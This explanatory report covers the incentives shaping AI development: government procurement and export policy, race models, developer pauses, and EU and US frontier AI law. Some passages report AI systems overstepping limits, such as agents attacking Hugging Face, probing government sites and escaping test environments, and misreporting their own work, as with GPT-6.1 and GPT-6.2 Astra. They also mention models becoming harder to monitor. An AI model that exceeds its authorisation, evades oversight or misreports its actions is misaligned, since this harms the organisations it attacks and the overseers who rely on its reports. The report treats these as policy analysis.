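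### The pressure to use Chinese chips

The central government also wants more of this computing to run on Chinese hardware. In June 2026 the NDRC was leading work on a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years on a national network of AI data centres. *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that state telecoms companies would run most of the network and Chinese suppliers would provide at least 80% of the core technology, including chips.

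A developer that rents from such a network may have to adapt its software to chips that are slower or less familiar than Nvidia's, which leaves its engineers less time to improve or test the model. *Study Times* gives this concern some indirect support. It reported that many centres linked to local governments had bought mid-tier or weaker chips that can't meet the demands of large language models, risking an oversupply of weak capacity while advanced capacity is scarce. However, it criticised the chips' performance, not their origin.

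The pressure to use domestic chips has a strategic purpose. American export controls already restrict which chips Chinese developers can buy, and a domestic supply would protect them from further restrictions. The pressure also hasn't prevented them from building strong models. *Red Lines* (2026), from the American think tank CNAS, notes that Zhipu's GLM-5 is compatible with Huawei chips and scored just behind leading American models on popular coding benchmarks. But compatibility doesn't show which chips Zhipu trained it on, or how much sooner Zhipu would have finished if it could have chosen chips freely. The pressure probably delays developers now and makes them more secure later, but the size of these effects is unknown.

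### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed controls on exports of 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. A Chinese company could therefore keep serving foreign customers from its own servers, but might need a licence to install the same model in a foreign data centre. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that, until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

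The export controls exempt technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for new open-source exports. Concordia AI concluded that the controls were "not the end of open weight".

The ministry named preventing misuse as one of its aims, and a licence could let officials ask about dangerous capabilities before a model leaves the country, which the current launch assessment mostly doesn't cover. But the draft is most lenient on open releases, which a developer can't monitor or withdraw afterwards. If misuse were the main concern, one would expect open releases to face the strictest rules. The draft looks more like an attempt to keep valuable technology at home without giving up the influence that open models bring, although the final list and the first licensing decisions could change this interpretation.

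### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The United States also uses its purchases to influence developers. The dispute over military use of Anthropic's Claude models was about the terms of sale. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the appeals court's opinion, Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

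In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use" of the models. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term, and the company refused. On 3 March Hegseth formally found that Claude presented a significant supply-chain risk. On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered that Anthropic's products be removed within 180 days.

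Two courts have reached opposite results. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted 2 to 1 to uphold the department's exclusion of Claude under a 2018 procurement security law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, notes that the majority found "ample support" for the department's position. The California court objected to the government's reason for acting, while the D.C. majority focused on whether the procurement law covered the risk.

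*Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'* (Eastman, 2026) summarises the government's argument that the military should not have to rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. The D.C. majority also accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. This is a reasonable worry for a military, because a supplier could change a model at a bad moment. But the same worry applies to almost any AI company that updates its models, including those that accepted the Pentagon's terms.

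On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Anthropic also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that the company warned that businesses could now be punished for refusing Pentagon demands.

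The department could have protected its operations by buying from someone else. The designation also stops contractors from building Claude into the department's systems, which makes it a stronger threat to other suppliers than a lost contract would be. By 20 November, the full court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026) wrote that day in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

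### More safeguards or fewer

Anthropic's two prohibitions were contract terms, not technical protections. Dropping them would not by itself have made the public version of Claude easier to jailbreak, but it would have removed one barrier to two dangerous uses. The "any lawful use" policy removes such barriers from other suppliers' contracts too, leaving the law as the main limit on how the department uses their models.

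In the summer, the same administration pushed Anthropic in the other direction by requiring security commitments before it would lift the export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The country and the company were the same in both disputes, so neither can explain the difference. The more likely explanation is that officials wanted stronger safeguards when they feared misuse by outsiders, but fewer restrictions on their own department's use.

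China's behaviour is broadly similar. Its government requires chatbots to refuse political content it considers a threat, and its police forces buy facial recognition to control unrest. This explanation doesn't cover everything, because an attack with a biological weapon would threaten any government, yet China's launch assessment has no heading for such attacks. Officials also have other goals, including measurable targets that they must weigh against safeguards that delay adoption or make a local project look less successful.

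CNAS argues that the most significant risks of Chinese AI come from the political system that builds and uses it. The Pentagon dispute suggests that multiparty governments can also want to remove limits on their own use of AI. Anthropic kept its limits, sued the government and won one of its two cases, so American courts offer some protection to developers that refuse to remove limits. If the D.C. Circuit's ruling survives, it will considerably weaken that protection for companies that depend on military customers.

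## Commercial competition and demand for safe products

Private customers and investors can't order an AI developer to change a model, but they can take their money elsewhere. This encourages safety when the people paying would suffer from a failure. A company that uses an AI agent to pay its invoices loses money if the agent pays the wrong supplier, so it has good reason to choose a more reliable agent. An insurer can charge more to cover such losses when a system is riskier, or refuse to cover them. Investors may sell their shares in a developer that looks likely to face lawsuits.

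Competition also rewards companies that rush their releases. The first company to offer a much better model can win customers before its rivals have anything comparable, then spend the revenue on chips and researchers. Testing delays the release and gives those rivals time to catch up. If a poorly tested model helps a criminal break into a hospital's network, the hospital suffers most of the harm, although it may never have bought anything from the developer.

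Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives can start a "race to the bottom". He described Anthropic's aim as a "race to the top" in which AI companies compete on safety.

### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of the pressure to rush. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

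Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is "enmity". A team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1. For a company, e would be low if second place were still profitable and high if losing meant bankruptcy.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. Capability and safety use the same scale, so a lead of 0.3 equals 30% of the advantage that a team could gain by dropping all its precautions. The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning, because its expected payoff from winning equals its safety level, s. However, the follower can overtake it by choosing a safety level more than Δ below the leader's. The follower has two options:

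- It can overtake, with a safety level just under s − Δ. Its expected payoff is then also just under s − Δ.
- It can stay behind. The leader then succeeds with probability s, and the follower values that success at 1 − e, so its expected payoff is s(1 − e).

Overtaking brings no gain if s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. So the highest safety level the leader can choose without making overtaking worthwhile is Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1. The table applies this to a lead of 0.3.

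| Enmity (e) | Most safety the leader can afford (Δ/e) | Follower's payoff from overtaking | Follower's payoff from staying behind | Chance of disaster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | At most 0.3 | 0.3 | 40% |
| 1 | 0.3 | At most 0 | 0 | 70% |

If the leader in the first row raised its safety to 0.8, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.5. Winning this way would be worth almost 0.5 to the follower, compared with 0.4 for staying behind, so it would take the risk.

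Armstrong and colleagues reach the same result but argue for it in words. The algebra supports them, except that if both teams choose at the same moment, the model also allows less safe outcomes. In these, the follower takes risks that it would regret if it won, and the leader has to cut its own safety to stay ahead. Δ/e is therefore an upper limit on the leader's safety, which could be lower.

The paper also averages the chance of disaster over all possible leads, assuming each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere in a fixed range. If that range runs from 0 to 1, the formula gives a 67% chance of disaster for two teams when e is 1, and 42% when e is 0.5. With five teams and e at 1, the chance rises to 83%, because the top two teams are likely to be closer together.

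Racing leaves the teams themselves worse off. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives a formula for each team's expected payoff from the race. For two teams at full enmity, the payoff is about 0.17, compared with 0.5 if both had committed to complete safety.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, knowing more about rivals makes the race more dangerous. At full enmity, the chance of disaster falls from 67% to 50% if neither team knows how capable either of them is. This is a problem for the AI industry because companies can use published benchmark scores to judge how close their rivals are. But Armstrong and colleagues also point out that secrecy makes it harder for companies to trust each other enough to agree on limits.

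### Whether precautions always slow a developer down

In this model, every gain in safety reduces capability by an equal amount. *To regulate or not* (2019), which presents a later race model, similarly assumes that safe development is slower and more expensive. Some precautions do involve this kind of trade-off. OpenAI's newest monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*), and the company can't use that computing power to train models or serve customers.

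Other safety work improves the product. In *ai arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected to the arms race model because developers have to make a system safe in some respects for it to work in the real world. One example is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI decided not to release in September 2026. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that it promised a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks without human help. But Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that it did worse than its predecessor in two tests, one of keeping to what the user had authorised and one of reporting what it had done. Anyone who hands a task to an agent wants both. The arms race model's assumption is therefore about right for monitoring and for time spent on tests, but too pessimistic about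 reliability.

Customers can also reduce the reward for skipping safety precautions. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models two developers that divide a market in proportion to their speed. If one of them skips precautions, there is some chance that customers will find out and refuse its product. A developer that becomes twice as fast as its careful rival by skipping precautions gets two-thirds of the market if customers don't find out. A 50% chance of discovery halves its expected share to one-third, the same share the careful rival gets when nobody finds out. This effect depends on customers being able to tell a careful developer from a careless one.

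In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people responded to a race roughly as these models predict. Participants chose unsafe development more often when they were behind. Participants also responded to their opponent's previous choice, and their attitudes to risk alone didn't explain their behaviour. This is only weak evidence about AI developers, because companies with engineers, lawyers and shareholders may behave differently from volunteers in a game.

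### The retreat from pledges to pause

Several developers once promised to pause development if their models came close to specified danger thresholds. In the race model, such a pledge commits a team to more safety than its lead might allow. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, outside reviewers, including university professors, found in mid-2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped these promises, which the reviewers called "moving the goalposts". They graded the companies for a report by the Future of Life Institute, which has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk. Several of them share the institute's concerns, which may influence how much they think the changes matter, but anyone can check whether a published commitment has changed. Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments in February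 2026, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

Anthropic and OpenAI have since given reasons for not stopping alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that the technology has great benefits. OpenAI argues that a company that holds back alone can lose ground to competitors, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Both arguments date from late 2026, so they may differ from the reasons the companies had when they changed their pledges. They are also not evidence of Google DeepMind's or Meta's reasons.

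Amodei's concern about authoritarian states amounts to high enmity towards Chinese developers, which in the race model lowers the level of safety that a leading American developer can maintain. Amodei also estimates that the US leads China by up to 6 to 12 months, while the gaps between American companies are a few months at most. A longer lead allows more safety, so the two effects partly offset each other.

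Economic modelling gives the companies' argument some support. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that each choose how much computing power to use to make AI more capable. A catastrophe at any one of them ruins all three, but each considers only its own share of the damage. In the model, when the companies race, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. A common limit on research would lengthen this to 69 months and cut the risk to 4.1%. Requiring every company to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety, without slowing research, would cut the risk only to 53.6%.

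The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions that Gan took from an illustrative scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then set the strength of competition so that the companies would choose to race at that speed. Customers also have no effect on the companies' payoffs, so the model can't show how strongly real markets reward haste.

The more useful result is that when a single company slows down, its rivals slow down only part of the way, so the industry gets only part of the reduction in risk that a common rule would bring. This is a good argument for a common rule but a weaker one for dropping a pledge before such a rule exists. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that six companies signed in September 2026, covers safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed, so Gan expects the race to continue as fast as before.

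Competition can also affect how companies write new promises. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, describes a risk policy that DeepSeek published on 3 December 2026. The policy sorts each planned open-weight model by comparing it with models that already exist:

- DeepSeek can publish a model that is weaker than the strongest open-weight model after the usual safety assessments.
- A model that matches or exceeds the strongest open-weight model needs further analysis and the approval of an internal ethics committee.
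- A model that matches the best closed models also needs evidence of a sufficient margin of safety.

The comparison makes some sense, because a weak model adds little danger if a stronger one is already publicly available. But whenever a rival publishes a more powerful open model, DeepSeek can publish more of its own models under the lightest review. Liu also questions whether companies will keep such promises when doing so conflicts with their commercial interests.

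### The pauses and delays of 2026

Both OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down in the second half of 2026, despite the incentives in the race models.

| Date | Decision | Reason the company gave | Other pressures at the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18 August | OpenAI paused some training | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and signs that its next model might reach a "Critical" level of hacking ability | Senator Bernie Sanders threatened action in the Senate |
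| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited internet access | Resignations, warnings from former researchers, a shortage of computing power |
| 28 September | OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra | The model fell short on safety | Two tests showed faults that customers would dislike |
| 30 November | Anthropic announced a delay in training its next model | A "higher standard of safety", with no incident behind it | The company had joined the stock market 11 days earlier |

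The August pause fits the explanation in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. OpenAI secured its research environments and expanded its monitoring of models' written reasoning, which are sensible remedies for agents that break out of a test. The 20% overhead would also be a lot to accept just for good publicity. However, TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026) reported the slowdown alongside the threat from Sanders, and a company that expects new laws has reason to show that it can restrain itself. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reported that the company's stated aim was to ensure the technology is safe, which is compatible with either motive.

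Despite the pause, the next model, GPT-6 Astra, was on sale by 11 September, less than four weeks later. OpenAI had also begun rewriting its safety framework after the model approached the "Critical" threshold, so the rule that had encouraged caution was changing. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a *Financial Times* report that in July OpenAI had disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

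KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* describes the September pause as the second in three months. The dates come from OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that before the September pause OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. That discussion followed resignations and public warnings by former researchers, so OpenAI's staff probably had some influence.

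OpenAI was also short of computing power, and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because of heavy use of Astra. Training models and serving customers require the same chips, so pausing training could have eased the shortage. OpenAI may therefore have had a commercial motive, but the security failures are enough to explain the pause.

In the 2013 race model, teams choose their level of safety once and learn about a disaster only after the race is over. Real developers get warnings along the way, and the model can't represent OpenAI's two pauses, which both followed a warning. Markets may therefore be less dangerous than the model implies when small failures come before large ones and the developer notices them.

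Customer demand best explains why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). A business wouldn't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did. OpenAI also lost fairly little by shelving the model, because customers already had plenty of new products. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in mid-November. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that in two tests the new models failed to mention obstacles to their work more often than GPT-6 Astra did. So the company will still release a model with some weaknesses in honest reporting.

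On the day it confirmed the cancellation, OpenAI also called for a stricter general rule. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding it for successful results. Such a rule would hurt OpenAI less if its rivals had to follow it too.

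Anthropic's delay is harder to attribute to a warning. The company moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January at the earliest. It also moved more than 100 technical employees from capability work to projects that include alignment, or making models act as people intend (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* (2026) adds that the company postponed some product launches. These are real sacrifices for a company whose American rivals are only a few months behind.

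The costs of a six-week training delay may be higher than its length suggests. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) notes that METR, an independent evaluator, had recently found Anthropic improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, six weeks brings about as much progress as three months did the year before. However, delaying one stage of one model costs less than a complete halt.

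Critics have questioned how much anyone should rely on such gestures. In September, Karpf (2026) objected in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. A slowdown that bound everyone would preserve Anthropic's lead. The November delay is less open to this objection, because Anthropic gave up some of its lead without a promise that rivals would follow. Expected regulation may still have influenced the decision, since Amodei announced the delay in an essay that proposed legislation and presented Anthropic's actions as first steps towards it.

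Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. This is some evidence that investors don't always punish caution, but it doesn't show that they reward it, because many things can move a newly listed share.

### Evidence that buyers pay for safety

Amodei's clearest evidence for a race to the top concerns employees. Many recruits join Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few do, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He claims only that something similar "sometimes" happens with customers.

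This account comes from the head of a company that benefits from it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may cite a practice that didn't really influence them, which would mislead other employers about its importance. Mowshowitz also objects that a company racing to the top encourages its rivals to race towards more powerful AI at the same time.

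Buyers don't always prefer stronger safeguards. Many of Fable 5's users wanted narrower ones, and Anthropic lost the Pentagon as a customer because it insisted on two restrictions. The military isn't a typical buyer, but the case shows that a developer can lose a contract for keeping a safeguard, not only for lacking one.

Some businesses prefer to control the safeguards themselves. Mistral told Axios that companies using its open-weight models can build in the controls their situation requires. This may suit a hospital that knows its own risks better than the developer does. But a careless customer can leave the controls out, and Mistral has a commercial interest in making this argument.

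DeepSeek's popularity suggests that many users care more about other things than safety. The Future of Life Institute gave the company a failing overall grade. Yet according to a Yicai headline of 30 November 2026, listed with Liu's article, DeepSeek had set a record and weekly use of Chinese models was nine times that of foreign ones. Low prices and downloadable weights probably attract many of these users, and few are likely to have compared safety grades. In the 2020 race model's terms, customers may have a low chance of finding out about weak precautions, and some wouldn't leave even if they did.

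Contracts would provide more direct evidence of demand for security. If a bank's tender required agents to pass a test of resistance to hijacking, and the bank then paid more for a model that passed, that would be strong evidence. A lower insurance premium for such a model would be similar evidence, but insurers have difficulty pricing the risk because they normally rely on past losses and developers replace their models every few months. An insurer that can't estimate the risk may exclude AI from the policy. The customer then bears the loss and still has a reason to choose carefully, but insurance prices no longer help it tell safe models from unsafe ones.

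### Harms that customers have little reason to prevent

Even well-informed buyers would mainly pay to avoid their own losses. The table shows how the incentive changes with the harm.

| Harm | Who bears it | What customers are likely to reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong answers and failed tasks | Mostly the customer | More reliable models, once the errors become visible |
| Data leaks and agent hijacking | The customer and the people in its records | Better security, although many buyers can't test for it |
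| Help with cyberattacks or biological weapons | Strangers | Little, because the user who causes the harm gets what they wanted |
| Surveillance and autonomous weapons | The people watched or attacked | Sometimes fewer restrictions |
| Loss of control | Potentially everyone | Little, until an incident affects customers |

Reputation gives developers some reason to prevent harms that don't affect their customers. A business may avoid a developer whose model was used in a well-known attack, even if the business lost nothing. This incentive is strongest when a harm is easy to trace to a particular model. It is weak for a biological attack whose planner used several tools, and reputational damage would come too late to prevent an irreversible loss of control.

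Liability could make a developer take account of harm to strangers even if its customers don't care about it. Amodei wants to keep existing liability but considers it insufficient without regulation, and Mowshowitz agrees. A court can award damages only after the harm has happened and someone has traced it to the developer. A company also can't pay out more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit is weakest for the disasters that the race models describe.

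## Legal duties on AI developers in the EU and the United States

Recent laws on frontier AI are intended to take effect earlier than liability can, by requiring developers to look for dangers before they release a model. The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all work in roughly the same way. Each uses a threshold to determine which developers it covers. Those developers must test their models and document the results, an authority can check what they did, and penalties are meant to make neglect cost more than compliance.

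### Where a legal duty can fail

The threshold is mainly an amount of computing, counted in the additions and multiplications that a company uses to train a model. A common estimate is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", which brings the strictest duties. The California and New York laws start at 10²⁶ operations. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, so the model would fall in the EU's top tier but under neither state's law.

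A developer can calculate the number of training operations before training starts, but it is only a rough guide to danger. According to DeepSeek's 2024 technical report, its V3 model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That makes about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's threshold. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, and R1 gave Colville's testers instructions for making anthrax. The EU can partly address this by designating smaller models that pose a systemic risk, a power noted in *Toward a Federal Framework* by CSIS, an American think tank.

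Testing and documentation are weak when the developer chooses the tests and nobody else repeats them. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to EU leaders in which three civil-society groups object that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing use and test results.

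Inspection depends on the company's cooperation. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations into its agents' attacks on other organisations. No court has ruled on the accusation. The last step, the penalty, fails if the fine is small compared with the profit from an early release, or if the company doesn't expect to be fined.

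### The EU's duties for general-purpose models

Companies that offer a general-purpose model in the EU must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. These duties began on 2 August 2025, but developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Open-weight developers are exempt from some of these duties unless their model poses a systemic risk.

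For a model with systemic risk, the developer must also notify the European Commission, the EU's executive. It must test the model, including with deliberate attacks, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act says little about how to do this. The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, whose safety chapter contains ten commitments. In outline, a company that signs it has to:

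- write a safety framework that sets out in advance which levels of risk it will accept
- examine at least four risks for each model: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattack, loss of control, and harmful manipulation
- add protections if a risk is too high, and hold the model back if they aren't enough
- send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model by the time it goes on sale

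According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), another commitment requires the company to assign four roles: oversight of risk, ownership of it, support and monitoring, and assurance. The company must also give the people in those roles enough staff, money, information and computing power to do their work, such as running safety tests.

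Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still show in some other way that it meets its legal duties. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. In 2025 Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it can demand information or access to a model, require protections, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. For smaller companies the ceiling is €15 million if that is higher, and refusing to answer a request can itself be fined, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block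 market access*. The Commission prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues and to use these powers when the dialogues aren't enough.

### Four months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to send them. Mätzler adds in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. Mätzler's firm represents AI companies before the office and had found the office's approach very cooperative until then.

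The Commission's tone hardened after a summer in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations during testing. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He also mentioned recalling models. In *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, Cornelißen (2026) considers the mention of recall in connection with specific incidents to be new.

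Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the office asked about outside evaluation, how companies monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of. In November the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

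By 6 December the Commission had neither opened formal proceedings nor fined anyone under these rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could begin in December or January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

The Act exempts research and pre-release testing, and any case will have to address that exemption. Both incidents happened during testing, so some lawyers think the Act doesn't cover them. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The lawyers' reading seems closer to the exemption's wording, at least for experimental models that nobody could buy. But a developer's failure to contain one model is also evidence of how well it assesses the risks of the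 models it sells, and the Commission could build a narrower case on that. If the exemption applies in full, the EU's main law on frontier AI barely regulates the stage of development at which these agents escaped.

### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments, came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the new enforcement powers did. It postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. Steptoe, a law firm, points out that the package did not defer the duties on general-purpose models.

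The EU kept its rules on catastrophic risks but delayed many of its rules on everyday quality. The delayed rules for high-risk systems require suitable accuracy, good training data and human oversight. Until they apply, someone rejected by a faulty hiring tool has to rely on older laws, such as those on discrimination and data protection.

The Omnibus also added the ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. Because it forbids a result, an inspector can test compliance by asking an app for a forbidden image. The duties on frontier models mostly require a process, and it is much harder to check whether a company thought carefully enough about loss of control.

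### California and New York

SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a report that summarises their risk assessment. The law also protects employees who report dangers and prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

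SB 53 covers a company's internal use of its own models, which the AI Act may not. The company's framework must address the risks of that use, including the risk that a model evades oversight, and the company must send summaries of its assessments of those risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services. On paper, this provision covers the danger of an agent breaking out of a laboratory.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments, it largely follows California's law, with similar thresholds, though CSIS notes that it has no whistleblower protections.

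| | EU AI Act and Code | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computing threshold | 10²⁵ operations, or designation | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Revenue threshold | None | $500 million | $500 million |
| Outside evaluation | Expected under the Code, with exceptions | Company must say whether it used any | Company must say whether it used any |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
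| Enforceable from | 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

The EU also covers a wider range of harm. American state laws define a catastrophe by thresholds such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the EU includes large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

Stricter American proposals have mostly failed. California's governor vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Drafts of both SB 53 and the RAISE Act required outside evaluation, but legislators removed the requirement. The exception is Illinois, whose recently approved SB 315 requires outside evaluation.

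California Attorney General Bonta's November 2026 suit against OpenAI shows some of the limits of these laws. The title page of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's unfair competition and nuisance statutes, which are much older than SB 53. Those statutes let the state ask a court to order changes at OpenAI, whereas SB 53 provides for a fine. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told the public it ran its tests under strict control, then missed signs that agents had already escaped. OpenAI learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it.

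### Federal pre-emption and the White House Accord

A federal law can override state laws on the same subject, which lawyers call pre-emption, and the Trump administration wants this for AI. An executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national law that would override existing and future state laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration needs either Congress or a court to agree with it.

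Neither had displaced SB 53 or the RAISE Act by June 2026, when CSIS's survey ends. According to Uuk, the Democrats have since won both chambers of Congress, partly because voters were concerned about AI and data centres. From January the White House will therefore need Democratic votes to pre-empt state laws through Congress. Democrats could accept pre-emption in exchange for stricter national rules, but a weak national law is now less likely.

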